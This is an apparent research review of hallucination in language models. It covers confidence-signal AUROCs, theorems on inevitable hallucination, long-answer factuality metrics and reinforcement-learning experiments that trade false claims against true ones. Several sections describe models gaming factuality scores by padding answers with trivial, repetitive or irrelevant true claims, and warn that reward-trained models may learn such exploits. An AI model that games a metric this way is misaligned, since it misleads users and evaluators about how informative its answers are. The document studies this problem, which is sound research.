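Yona and colleagues find that published AUROCs for realistic factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85, citing three studies. Farquhar and colleagues averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task, using a method that samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary. Savage and colleagues got at most 0.79 from GPT-4 on medical questions. Kang and colleagues got only 0.68 to 0.72 from GPT-4o-mini on biographies, the task closest to rare facts. Three studies are weak evidence for a general range, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini are old models.

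The second piece of evidence is a plot of results from a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, cut the original 4,326 questions to 1,000. They removed near-duplicates (119 questions asked when various Colombian municipalities were founded), questions whose sources disagreed, and questions that leading models all got right. They then tested 13 models without search. These are seven of them, with all figures in percent:

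| Model | Questions attempted | Accuracy | Attempted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.9 | 55.3 | 55.9 |
| GPT-5 | 94.6 | 50.9 | 53.8 |
| GPT-4o | 97.0 | 34.4 | 35.5 |
| o4-mini | 96.5 | 23.0 | 23.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35.5 | 19.2 | 54.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 40.4 | 17.3 | 42.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.9 | 12.5 | 36.9 |

Yona and colleagues plot accuracy against attempted accuracy. Eight of the 13 models answered more than 94% of the questions, so their accuracy and attempted accuracy are nearly equal and they lie along the diagonal. Four answered only 34% to 42% and lie well to the left of it. No model is in the top right corner, where it would answer nearly every question and nearly always be right. Yona and colleagues interpret this as a lack of discrimination.

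The plot partly reflects missing knowledge. A model that knew a fifth of the answers, and could tell perfectly which fifth, would be at the top left, with 20% accuracy and 100% attempted accuracy. The better evidence for the conjecture is that no model appears there either. Claude Opus 4 attempted about a third of the questions and still got 46% of those wrong.

Even so, the plot shows how models behaved, and a model may have a better confidence signal than its behavior suggests. A model's position on the plot also depends on the prompt. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), removing some cautionary wording from the prompt cut GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA from 72% to 35%. Under both prompts, in all eight cases tested, models abstained more often on questions they got wrong than on questions they got right. The wording greatly changed the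 threshold for abstaining, but the models could still partly distinguish the two kinds of question. The plotted models all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer leaderboards are a better guide to whether that corner of the plot is still empty.

A cleaner test compares one model with itself. When Kalai and colleagues allowed GPT-5-mini to abstain on SimpleQA instead of forcing it to answer, its errors fell by 73% and its right answers by 27%. If confidence scores follow a bell curve, an AUROC of about 0.8, which is within the published range, would produce these reductions.

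The simulation makes abstention on rare facts look better than it is, because the simulated model starts with only 25 errors per hundred questions, whereas GPT-5-mini made 77 when forced to answer. To get from 77 errors to 5, a model with bell-shaped scores would have to withhold about half of its right answers at an AUROC of 0.85. At 0.95 it would still have to withhold about a fifth, which is not negligible.

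### What the theorems assume

Yona and colleagues also appeal to mathematical results. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved the original version of the bound on arbitrary facts such as birthdays. In its simplest form, it is

- hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen exactly once in training − miscalibration − two small terms

The small terms shrink as the training set grows and as false statements outnumber true ones. The reasoning behind the bound goes in three steps:

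1. The share of facts seen exactly once is a good estimate of how often the next fact in real text will be one the model has never seen.
2. A calibrated model must generate unseen statements about that often.
3. Nothing in the training data separates the true unseen statements from the false ones, and there are vastly more false ones, so nearly all the unseen statements it generates are false.

"Calibrated" here refers to how often the model produces a piece of information, not to its stated confidence. A model later trained to say "I don't know" no longer meets this condition, so the bound no longer implies that it must hallucinate. Kalai and Vempala write that their result should not be taken to mean hallucination is inevitable. Their setting is also very simple, with error-free training data, at most one fact per document and no prompts.

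Kalai and colleagues extended the bound to models that receive prompts and whose training data includes "I don't know". They also tied it to discrimination, meaning sorting statements into valid and invalid. If a model's own probabilities are used for the sorting, its error rate when generating is at least about twice its error rate when sorting, less some correction terms. But they argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, meaning models straight out of pretraining. Their counterexample is a program with a database of questions and answers and a calculator, which never hallucinates because it replies "I don't know" to everything else, and so answers very few questions.

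Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, study how much such a system must leave out. In their setting, the "language" is an infinite set of valid statements, and the model sees only valid examples. It knows that the true language belongs to some list of candidates, but not which one it is. They ask for two things as the examples accumulate:

- consistency: the model eventually produces only valid statements
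- breadth: the model can eventually produce every valid statement it has not yet seen

They prove that no model in a large class, which includes models that write one word at a time, can have both properties for most interesting lists of candidates. The theorem applies when the true language can never be identified from valid examples alone. If a model had both properties, its possible outputs would match the true language exactly. An observer could then identify the language by testing which statements the model can produce, contradicting that assumption. The result also holds for a model that may omit any finite number of valid statements, provided its set of possible outputs eventually stops changing.

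Abstention is compatible with this theorem, because a model that abstains gives up breadth, and consistency without breadth is always achievable. A model can also have both consistency and breadth if its training includes invalid examples labeled as invalid, which is roughly what later training with human feedback provides. The theorem contains no critical hallucination rate below which output diversity must drop drastically, although Yona and colleagues summarize it that way. Developers would need to know how much valid output a model must miss at a given rate of hallucination, which Kalavasis and colleagues list as an open problem.

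*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) allows abstention from the start and finds that the impossibility becomes a limit on coverage, because for some families of questions no program can guarantee correct answers to all of them. Korvin's birth date isn't in such a family. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) finds that a model that must cover the valid statements promptly can't avoid all errors, but can keep them rare. Neither paper gives an error rate for a real chatbot.

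### Detectors that score higher

The numerical part of the conjecture is easier to test. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) describes probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. The best ones reach an AUROC above 0.96 on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge quiz questions. So for well-known facts, it was already untrue that 0.95 is far above any method reported for knowledge-intensive tasks, as Yona and colleagues write.

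On long answers, the same kind of probe has an AUROC of about 0.9. With a cut-off that wrongly flags 10% of the genuine names and other entities, it catches about two-thirds of the invented ones. In an answer with 75 genuine entities and 25 invented ones, it would remove about 17 invented ones and 7 or 8 genuine ones. The simulated signal with an AUROC of 0.71 would withhold about 27 right answers for the same reduction.

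*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) reports 0.94 to 0.96 from an even simpler probe, on three test sets and three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Those figures are probably slightly inflated because they come from whichever layer of the network worked best in each case.

Other results suggest caution about single high scores:

- In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026), one method applied to one small model, Gemma 3 4B, scores 0.97 on biomedical questions, 0.81 on TriviaQA and 0.63 on NQ-Open, another set of open questions.
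- GPT-5's stated confidence reaches 0.92 in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), but the test had 108 questions and GPT-5 got only about six wrong. GPT-5.5 got none wrong, so its AUROC was undefined.
- *OpenHalDet* (2026) tests four detectors that see only a model's text output. With Qwen3-8B, they average 0.60 to 0.63 over eight question-answering sets.
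- On 200 TriviaQA questions for each of two small models, the best detectors in *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) score 0.84 and 0.89. A crude measure of word overlap between repeated answers does about as well as the more elaborate methods.

A detector can also score well by detecting quirks in the wording of a benchmark's true and false answers. *PARALLAX* (2026) therefore compares every AUROC above 0.85 with that of a text-only baseline. If the detector leads by less than 0.05, the model's internal signal may contribute little to its high score.

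None of the high scores comes from questions as obscure as SimpleQA's. The claim that no method comes near 0.95 is wrong for familiar facts, where a model can abstain while withholding few right answers. Nobody has refuted the claim for rare facts, but the three studies behind the published range hardly establish it.

Confidence signals are not fixed and may still improve. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes small Qwen models whose confidence scores for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily before training. After training, the overlap shrank and the AUROC reached about 0.75.

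Some researchers go further and hold that models already encode which of their statements are true, but that current probes are too crude to detect this. Yona and colleagues doubt that this holds for all rare facts. They note that probes trained on one kind of question often fail on another, and that models make some errors with high internal confidence. They add that OpenAI researchers trained a model to confess deliberate rule-breaking and found that the skill didn't carry over to hallucinations. If a model has absorbed a wrong birth date for Korvin as firmly as a right one, its internal state may contain nothing for a probe to find. More knowledge would fix that error, but neither abstaining nor hedging (which Yona and colleagues prefer for doubtful answers) would catch it.

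## Measuring what long answers leave out: LongFact and its successors

On SimpleQA, a grader can count every abstention. The text of a biography doesn't show which facts are missing, so measuring omissions requires an estimate of how much the answer should have contained. The first widely used score for long answers did not use such an estimate. Later scores set an expected number of claims in advance or list the expected facts for each question.

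### How an evaluator turns an answer into a score

Nearly all of these scores use the same procedure:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims.
2. A program looks for evidence about each claim, in Wikipedia or through a search engine.
3. A language model reads the evidence and labels the claim as supported or unsupported.
4. The program turns the labels into a score.

FActScore (Min et al., 2023) checks claims against Wikipedia. For each claim, it retrieves the five most relevant passages, places them before the claim and asks a model "True or False?" (Lage and Ostermann, 2025, *OpenFActScore*). The score is the share of claims that Wikipedia supports, so it measures only precision.

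Abstentions and very short answers can distort such a score. The software Min and colleagues released can exclude abstentions, as their own evaluation did, but this option is off by default, so users may unknowingly score "I could not find anything about her" as if it were a biography. The software also lowers the score of any answer with fewer than ten claims, or about two sentences. This prevents "Edda Korvin was an engineer" from scoring 100%, but an answer with ten safe claims still would.

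A claim can be true even when the source used to check it doesn't support it. FActScore checks a biography against the person's own Wikipedia page. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the example of the actor Lanny Flaherty. His page doesn't support the true claim that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*, but the film's page does. Searching the whole web reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) had people compare 320 claims with Google results. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted under 3%, and were inconclusive for the other 42%. Metrics with only two labels count that 42% as errors.

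The score also depends on which models do the splitting and checking. Lage and Ostermann list scores of 73%, 60% and 50% for the same set of GPT-4 biographies. The ranking of the models they compared hardly changed, so precision scores are useful for comparing models within one study but not across studies.

In 2024, Jerry Wei and colleagues extended the method beyond biographies. Their LongFact test has 2,280 prompts on 38 topics, all written by GPT-4, and their evaluator, SAFE, uses Google Search instead of Wikipedia. SAFE first rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, for example by naming the film in "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford." It then discards claims it classifies as irrelevant and runs up to five searches for each remaining claim. Zhao and colleagues found that SAFE took 28 minutes and cost about 50 cents per answer. On 786 claims, SAFE agreed with human annotators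 84% of the time, compared with 70% for FActScore.

### Asking for K claims

Wei and colleagues also proposed a score that includes recall. In open-ended writing nobody can define the complete set of expected facts, as *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out, so the score replaces that set with a number, K, for how many supported facts the user wants. If an answer has S supported claims and N unsupported ones, then

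- precision P = S/(S + N)
- recall R = min(S/K, 1)
- F1@K = 2PR/(P + R), or 0 if S is 0

The last line is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either is low. Suppose one system writes 10 claims, all true, and another writes 50, of which 45 are true.

| Answer | Precision | Recall, K = 10 | F1@10 | Recall, K = 64 | F1@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 true | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 16% | 0.27 |
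| 45 of 50 true | 90% | 100% | 0.95 | 70% | 0.79 |

The short answer scores higher at K = 10, but the order reverses between K = 11 and K = 12, and at K = 64 the long answer scores much higher. Someone who wants a dozen facts should therefore prefer the long answer, even with its five errors.

The formula also implies a confidence threshold for adding claims. While an answer has fewer than K true claims, F1@K simplifies to 2S/(S + N + K), and adding a claim raises the expected score if its probability of being true is more than half the current score. For the long answer at K = 64, the threshold is 39%. Because the score can't exceed 1, the threshold can't exceed 50%, so a claim that is as likely to be true as false is always worth adding until the answer has K true claims. After that, recall can't rise, so a new claim has to be at least about as reliable as the average claim in the answer.

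Deleting Korvin's ten doubtful claims, half of which are true, raises F1@10 from 0.89 to 0.97 but lowers F1@64 from 0.51 to 0.45. Whether omitting doubtful claims improves the score depends entirely on K, and there is no principled way to choose K. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims that all the tested models produced on a given kind of task. Adding a few models that produce many claims can then lower the other models' recall, even though their answers haven't changed.

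Jafari and colleagues object that the right number of facts depends on the question and on how much detail the person wants, neither of which can be inferred from the length of other models' answers. A fixed K is especially unfair to answers about obscure subjects. If the public record holds only twelve facts about someone, an answer that states all twelve and nothing else scores 0.32 at K = 64. The model could raise its score by adding guesses that each have a one-in-six chance of being right.

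F1@K also counts all supported claims equally. Song and colleagues found that SAFE extracts claims such as "3.2 is a number" and splits one sentence about Longwood House, a Napoleonic museum, into four overlapping claims, the first being that it is a place. All four count toward K. VeriScore tries to extract only verifiable claims, and annotators preferred its lists to SAFE's in 93% of cases. But it still requires a value for K, as do newer methods, including *FactCorrector* (2026).

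### What extra length costs

F1@K rewards length up to a point, so it matters how much accuracy drops as answers get longer. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people, varying only the requested length, from 100 to 500 words. To check the claims, they built a cheaper evaluator that searches Wikipedia first, then runs a single Google search for each claim Wikipedia doesn't support. It agreed with the annotators on 89% of claims.

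For biographies, precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at about 500. For 140 subjects other than people, such as the Hendra virus, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. These are small declines for a fivefold increase in length. If the number of claims grows in proportion to the number of words, the longest biographies contained nearly five times as many true claims as the shortest and almost nine times as many unsupported ones, and about nine in ten of the added claims were true.

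Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations for the decline. One is that errors build up, because a model that has written something false goes on to write sentences consistent with it. They marked each claim in a biography as right or wrong and measured how well one error predicted another. An error made the next claim slightly more likely to be wrong, with a correlation of about 0.1, but had no clear effect on later claims. They also planted errors, such as changing Harrison Ford's birth date in the opening sentence from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943, and let GPT-4o continue. This lowered the precision of the first sentences from 97% to 83%, but the precision of the rest was 91.2%, compared with 90.8% without the planted errors.

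Another explanation is that the model loses accuracy because it has more text to take into account. In a test of this, GPT-4o wrote about a person's early life and then wrote 200 words about their career. As the early-life section grew from 100 words to about 400, the precision of the career section fell from 92.5% to 92.3%. When the first section covered personal life instead, precision rose slightly.

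That left the possibility that the model runs out of facts it knows well, for example when it has to write 400 words about an obscure person's childhood. Zhao and colleagues compared 400 words on one topic with 400 words divided between two, combining the results so that both conditions covered the same topics at the same total length. Consistent with this explanation, dividing the space raised precision in every pairing, by 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points. For early life and personal life, it rose from 82.5% to 85.4%.

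The tests against the first two explanations are convincing for GPT-4o, the only model in the study. The case for exhaustion is less direct, since nobody measured the model's knowledge. The evaluator may also contribute to the decline. Longer answers contain more minor details, which are harder to find in Wikipedia or on Google, so the evaluator is more likely to label true ones unsupported.

If exhaustion is the main cause, a word limit works much like a confidence cut-off. Asking for 100 words instead of 500 then only moves the answer along the existing frontier between precision and informativeness, but a developer could report the four-point gain in precision as a reduction in hallucination.

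### Filling the space with claims nobody would dispute

A model that has run out of reliable facts can avoid guessing by writing that the person it is describing was a human being, or by repeating itself. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, note that an answer repeating "Biden is a human" ten times gets perfect precision. F1@K has the same weakness, because ten true claims paraphrased into 64 claims score 1.00 at K = 64.

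To see how easily a model could learn this, Jiang and colleagues wrote a few sample biographies in each of two bad styles, one full of trivial claims and one repetitive. They generated more biographies in the same styles and used them to train Mistral 7B and the much weaker GPT-2 from 2019. They then scored the models' output with FActScore, with and without a filter called Core.

| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
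|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, trivial | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trivial | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4% | 5.4% |

GPT-2 has very little information about most of these people, yet its trivial biographies scored 28 points higher than Mistral's ordinary ones. Repetition worked less well for GPT-2, probably because a model needs at least one correct fact to repeat.

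Core is a filter that runs after an answer has been split into claims and selects which ones to check. It starts from a short list of claims that are true of almost any subject, such as "this person exists" and "this person is famous". The less predictable a claim is from that list, the more weight it gets. Core then selects the set of claims with the greatest total weight, provided that no claim in the set implies another. If an answer states that Korvin was an engineer, a bridge engineer and a Hungarian bridge engineer, it keeps at most one of those claims.

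In another test, Jiang and colleagues falsified about half of the supported claims in a set of biographies and then added trivial or repetitive sentences. With enough padding, the falsified biographies got higher FActScores than the originals, but this never happened with Core. A simpler defense is to delete repeated sentences, as Seo, Lim and colleagues (2024) do in *DAHL*, a test of biomedical answers, but this catches copies more easily than paraphrases.

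Core relies on other models to judge whether one claim implies another, and on medical questions it also lowered the score of ordinary answers, from 83% to 71%. It does not solve the original problem either, since an answer with only three informative and true claims about Korvin still has a precision of 100%. These loopholes matter more when developers use such scores as training rewards, because a model may then learn to exploit them without anyone teaching it to.

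### Listing the facts and weighing them

Counting claims can't distinguish an answer that omits Korvin's most famous bridge from one that omits her primary school. Jafari and colleagues therefore replace K with a list of reference facts, which they build in April 2026's *Beyond Precision* as follows:

1. Retrieve documents for the question from Wikipedia or Google.
2. Have a language model extract short facts from each passage.
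3. Group near-duplicates and keep one fact from each group.
4. Have a language model rate each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and from 1 to 5 for salience, meaning how central it is to the subject.
5. Convert both ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and add them to get the fact's importance.

A judge then reads the answer and decides which of the listed facts it states or clearly implies. Plain recall is the share of listed facts that the answer covers. Weighted recall is the total importance of the covered facts divided by the total importance of all listed facts.

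Suppose Korvin's list has three facts. Her profession gets the top rating on both scales, so its importance is 2. Her birth date gets 4 and 3, which makes 1.25, and her primary school gets 2 and 1, which makes 0.25. An answer with the profession and the birth date has a plain recall of 67% and a weighted recall of 93%. An answer with the birth date and the school has the same plain recall, but its weighted recall is only 43%.

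Jafari and colleagues tested six small or older models on the 183 FActScore biographies, 200 LongFact prompts and 200 prompts from LongForm, a set that a language model wrote to fit existing documents. These are the LongFact results, with every fact weighted equally:

| Model | Precision | Recall | Claims per listed fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.9% | 30.3% | 4.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 34.4% | 31.8% | 4.7 |
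| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.5% | 34.7% | 5.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.5% | 37.9% | 4.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 38.6% | 42.6% | 5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28.6% | 44.4% | 8.1 |

The last two rows show that longer answers aren't always more complete. Gemini made over 50% more claims than GPT-4o mini, but its recall was less than two points higher and its precision was ten points lower.

The paper's main conclusion is that models do substantially better on precision than on recall. This holds for all six models on biographies and LongForm, but three have higher recall than precision on LongFact. Models also covered the few most important facts more reliably than the full list, which suggests that the facts they omit are often less important.

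The absolute numbers should be read with more caution because Jafari and colleagues check claims only against the documents they have already retrieved for the question, without a separate search for each claim. A true claim that those documents don't mention counts as unsupported. By this method, GPT-4o mini's precision on biographies was 13%, whereas human annotators gave the original ChatGPT 58% on the same task.

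Recall on biographies was also very low. The best model covered 11% of a list that averaged 11 facts, or little more than one fact per person. The instructions for making the list may partly explain this. They ask for specific, unique or unusual facts and discourage general ones, so the list will tend to contain facts that a sensible short biography leaves out. One sample fact combines an actor's breakout role, his character's name, the network and the years of the series. Because the judge has to be strict, a biography that omits only the years could get no credit for that fact.

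### Lists that people have checked

GAMUT, a benchmark from Meta, avoids some of these problems by having people verify the lists. Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, wrote 1,813 questions about photographs, most of them taken with smart glasses. A wearer might look at a plate of jollof rice and ask what the dish is and how to make it. Gemini 3.1 Pro researched each question and drafted a checklist, which a trained team then corrected. The checklists average 15 items at three levels of importance.

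A judge marks each item as met, partly met, missing or contradicted. A missing item scores 0, while a contradicted one scores −2 and counts double in the denominator. A doubtful answer to an item therefore raises the expected score only if it is roughly two-thirds likely to be right, a much stricter standard than F1@K ever applies below K.

| Model | Met | Partly met | Missing | Contradicted | GAMUT score |
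|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.2% | 11.5% | 29.2% | 4.1% | 58.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.3% | 13.5% | 38.6% | 2.6% | 53.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.2% | 12.9% | 32.6% | 5.2% | 50.5 |
| GPT-4o | 29.7% | 12.6% | 54.3% | 3.4% | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 27.3% | 10.6% | 50.7% | 11.5% | 13.7 |

All 14 models in the study left out far more items than they contradicted. The two Claude models illustrate the tradeoff. The newer one contradicted half as many items as the older one, but it also met fewer and omitted more. If a partly met item gets half credit and importance is ignored, the newer model scores higher only when the penalty for a contradiction is more than about 1.4 times the credit for a met item. GAMUT's penalty is higher than that, so the newer model scores higher on GAMUT. When the question named the subject and the photograph was removed, the older model scored higher,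 62.1 to 59.9.

Some of the omissions come from failing to recognize what is in the picture, since every model scored higher when the subject was named, with Gemini 3.1 Pro reaching 73.7. The checklist can also reveal any omission of a listed fact, but it reveals an error only if the error contradicts something on the list. A model could invent a festival at which people eat jollof rice without losing a point. GAMUT shows that omission is common, but it can't show how many false claims the answers contained.

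Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted the checklists and graded the answers, and it also ranked first. Claude Opus 4.8 graded the same answers and produced an identical ranking, so it is unlikely that Gemini favored its own answers when grading. The checklists could still favor facts that Gemini tends to mention, although human reviewers corrected them.

### When nobody can write the list

Many questions don't require any particular fact. If someone asks which dishes use a certain ingredient, two answers can name entirely different dishes and be equally good, but scoring them against a fixed list of required dishes would mark both as incomplete. GAMUT handles this with items such as "mention at least two of the following seven", plus extra credit for each further dish, and 86% of its questions need at least one item of this kind. A correct dish that isn't among the seven still gets no credit. Jafari and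 colleagues' method is harsher, because a true claim missing from the retrieved documents adds nothing to recall and also lowers precision.

Lists also handle vague answers awkwardly. A strict judge gives "born in the early 1920s" no more credit than no answer. GAMUT gives half credit for an answer in the right direction, such as the correct genus without the species, but half is a convention and doesn't measure how much information the answer kept.

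A harder problem is that users may not say what they want. "Tell me about Edda Korvin" could come from a pupil who needs three sentences or from a historian who cares mainly about her unbuilt designs. Scoring against a list of forty facts penalizes the pupil's short answer, while a list of five gives the historian's answer no credit for covering those designs. Importance ratings don't solve this, because the rating model gets only the same five-word prompt, which doesn't show who is asking.

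Making a good list takes a lot of work, even when it is possible. Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues found that ordinary annotators couldn't improve on the machine-drafted checklists, so a small in-house team had to improve them over several rounds. Nobody does this work for the questions people ask chatbots every day. For those questions, a developer can compare a more cautious model's answers with the previous model's to see what it omits, but this comparison misses any fact that both models leave out.

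## Two training experiments that counted the true claims

Developers can count a model's true claims before and after training to find out what it loses when it learns to make fewer false ones. In two experiments that did this, false claims fell by half or more, while true claims held steady or increased.

Both experiments used reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, a program gives each one a score called the reward, and training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) trained a small Meta model with a three-part reward. Chen, Asai and colleagues used a reward of either 1 or 0.

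### Why rewarding precision favors short answers

A model rewarded for precision can most easily increase its reward by writing less, because getting one fact right is far easier than getting fifty right.

In the first stage of Meta's training, the model wrote ten answers to each question and learned to imitate the most precise one. Its average precision rose by 10.9 percentage points, but the number of true claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

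In another version, the model then learned from pairs of more and less accurate answers. The more accurate answer tends to be shorter because it lacks the false statements, so a model can learn to be brief instead of accurate. To prevent this, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues kept only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 10%. Precision ended 22.8 points above the original model's, and the number of true claims recovered to 25.7. But a GPT-4o judge preferred the new answers to the original model's only 37.8% of the time, so an answer's usefulness depends on more than its length and number of true claims.

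### A reward with three parts

For an answer with T claims, F of them true, Meta's reward is

- F/(T + 1) + λ·log(1 + F) + μ·(1 if a judge prefers the answer to the base model's, otherwise 0)

The first part is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when an answer contains no claims. The second rewards detail, and the logarithm makes each further true claim worth less than the one before. The third is meant to keep the answer relevant. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count.

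Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* that the added 1 also discourages very short answers. An answer with one true claim and no false ones, such as "Edda Korvin was an engineer", now scores 0.5 instead of a perfect score. Ten true claims with no false ones score 0.91, and fifty score 0.98.

The first part also implies a confidence threshold. Adding a claim raises this part's expected score if the claim's probability of being true is above F/(T + 1), the answer's current score. Korvin's first draft, with 24 true claims out of 30, scores 0.77, so a new claim must be more than 77% likely to be true to raise the expected score. The model can raise its score by dropping claims below that threshold or by adding easy ones above it, even if they have little to do with the question.

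Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from 2024, with different weights. They tested each version on six sets of questions that call for long answers. They used VeriScore to check the claims in the answers and GPT-4o to compare the answers with the original model's.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | True claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
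| Before training | | | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The precision-only reward unexpectedly raised the number of true claims from 23.5 to 30.0, but the win rate fell to 43.5%, apparently because some of the added facts were irrelevant. Adding the detail term raised both precision and the number of true claims, but lowered the win rate further, to 36.9%. Padding explains all three changes, since adding general statements that are certainly true improves both precision and detail.

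In an early experiment, someone asked the model who Leon Wildes was. It answered that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer scored high on both precision and detail, although it gave only one fact about Wildes.

The relevance term largely fixed this. With μ at 0.1, winning the judge's comparison adds as much reward as ten points of precision. Training on precision and relevance together raised the win rate to 54.4% and increased precision by 23.1 points, with 23% more true claims and about half as many unsupported ones. This is the paper's main result, and it used a reward with no separate detail term. Weighting detail heavily produced 88% more true claims than the original model, but the win rate dropped to 45.7%.

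The main model's extra true claims were unevenly distributed across the six question sets. On two sets, the count rose by less than half a claim per answer. About two-fifths of the total increase came from one set of especially difficult prompts, where true claims rose from 7.8 to 20.2 per answer and the win rate was 47.1%. Precision improved much more broadly, rising by at least 19 points on every set.

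Two answers about Bellevue Hospital in New York show both kinds of change. The original model listed the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine among the hospital's psychiatrists, named the wrong founder and invented a figure for annual emergency visits. The trained model left all of this out and added the street address. It also wrote that the hospital offers many medical specialties and that, like many others, the hospital responded to the COVID-19 pandemic. Each of those statements adds as much to a count of true claims as the address does.

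### An all-or-nothing reward

Chen, Asai and colleagues tried to prevent padding by removing partial credit. In their October 2025 experiment, a checking model compared the whole answer with retrieved web pages. The reward was 1 if it found no contradiction and 0 if it found any. A thirty-claim biography with one wrong date would get 0, the same as a complete fabrication, and adding true statements wouldn't raise the reward.

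However, the checker is instructed not to treat omissions as errors, and "I don't know" earns the full reward. The reward also favors short answers. If each claim independently had a 90% chance of passing the check, an answer with ten claims would earn the reward 35% of the time and one with thirty claims 4% of the time.

A penalty for changing too much discourages the model from writing very short answers. Training maximizes the reward minus β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's word probabilities have moved from the original model's. The original model writes full biographies, so a model that replaced them all with single sentences would incur a large penalty. In one test with β at 0.001, the model wrote very short answers and its win rate fell. With β at 0.003, its answers stayed informative. The right value probably depends on the model, because the main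 8-billion-parameter version kept its win rate with β at 0.001.

Chen, Asai and colleagues also stopped training if the score on any of ten tests of general ability fell by more than 10%, so the small losses on those tests partly reflect the stopping rule.

The main experiment used Qwen3-8B, a small open reasoning model. These are the counts for its biographies:

| | Before training | After training |
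|---|---|---|
| Claims | 30.0 | 13.6 |
| True claims | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| Other claims | 21.2 | 5.0 |
| Precision (true ÷ all) | 29% | 63% |

The paper's own hallucination rates, 76.2% before and 45.8% after, imply lower precision of 24% and 54%. The difference probably arises because the paper averages its rates across biographies, so a short biography counts as much as a long one.

The shorter answers also did well on AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers to general requests with those of a reference model. The win rate went from 59.4% to 59.3%, or from 54.7% to 53.9% after adjusting for length. Training the same model with VeriScore as the reward lowered the adjusted figure to 42.2%. That reward apparently lacked Meta's relevance term, so it is best compared with the precision-only version in Meta's experiment, which also did worse in the judge's comparisons.

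The same training taught the model to abstain on short questions:

| | PopQA, before | PopQA, after | GPQA, before | GPQA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 71.2% | 26.8% | 50.0% | 28.3% |
| Abstained | 8% | 55.2% | 1% | 27.5% |
| Attempted accuracy | 22.3% | 40.2% | 49.4% | 60.9% |

PopQA asks about people and things of varying fame, and GPQA consists of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Judging from the figures, right answers on PopQA fell from about 20.4% to 18.0%, so the model lost one right answer for roughly every 18 errors it avoided. On GPQA it lost one for about every five errors avoided. When forced to guess, the model scored slightly higher than before training on both tests, so it could still produce the right answers it had stopped giving.

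### The same number of true claims may not mean the same claims

Chen, Asai and colleagues conclude from the biography counts that the model learned to filter out uncertain statements and keep the supported ones. To keep 98% of the true claims while removing 76% of the others, a filter with bell-shaped confidence scores would need an AUROC of about 0.97, whereas probes of a model's internal activity reach only about 0.9 on long answers.

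A model can get the same counts in easier ways. The original model probably wrote as much about obscure people as about famous ones, and got almost everything about the obscure ones wrong. Replacing its claims about an obscure person with a statement of limited knowledge removes many errors and hardly any true claims. The trained model did learn to acknowledge uncertainty about particular subjects.

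It may also have replaced specific facts with safer ones. If Korvin's biography lost her birth date and gained the statement that she worked in Europe, the number of true claims would be unchanged. We can't tell this apart from real filtering using the averages, because they don't show which claims were kept or how specific they were.

Either way, a weak model has more to gain. Qwen3-8B started with 21 doubtful claims per biography, whereas GPT-4o's biographies were over 90% accurate even at 500 words in the length experiment by Zhao and colleagues. A model whose biographies contain 27 true claims and 3 false ones can improve its precision by at most ten points. Most of the easy gain from no longer inventing whole careers would be gone, and the remaining errors are likely to be harder to detect because the model's confidence in them may be as high as in its true claims.

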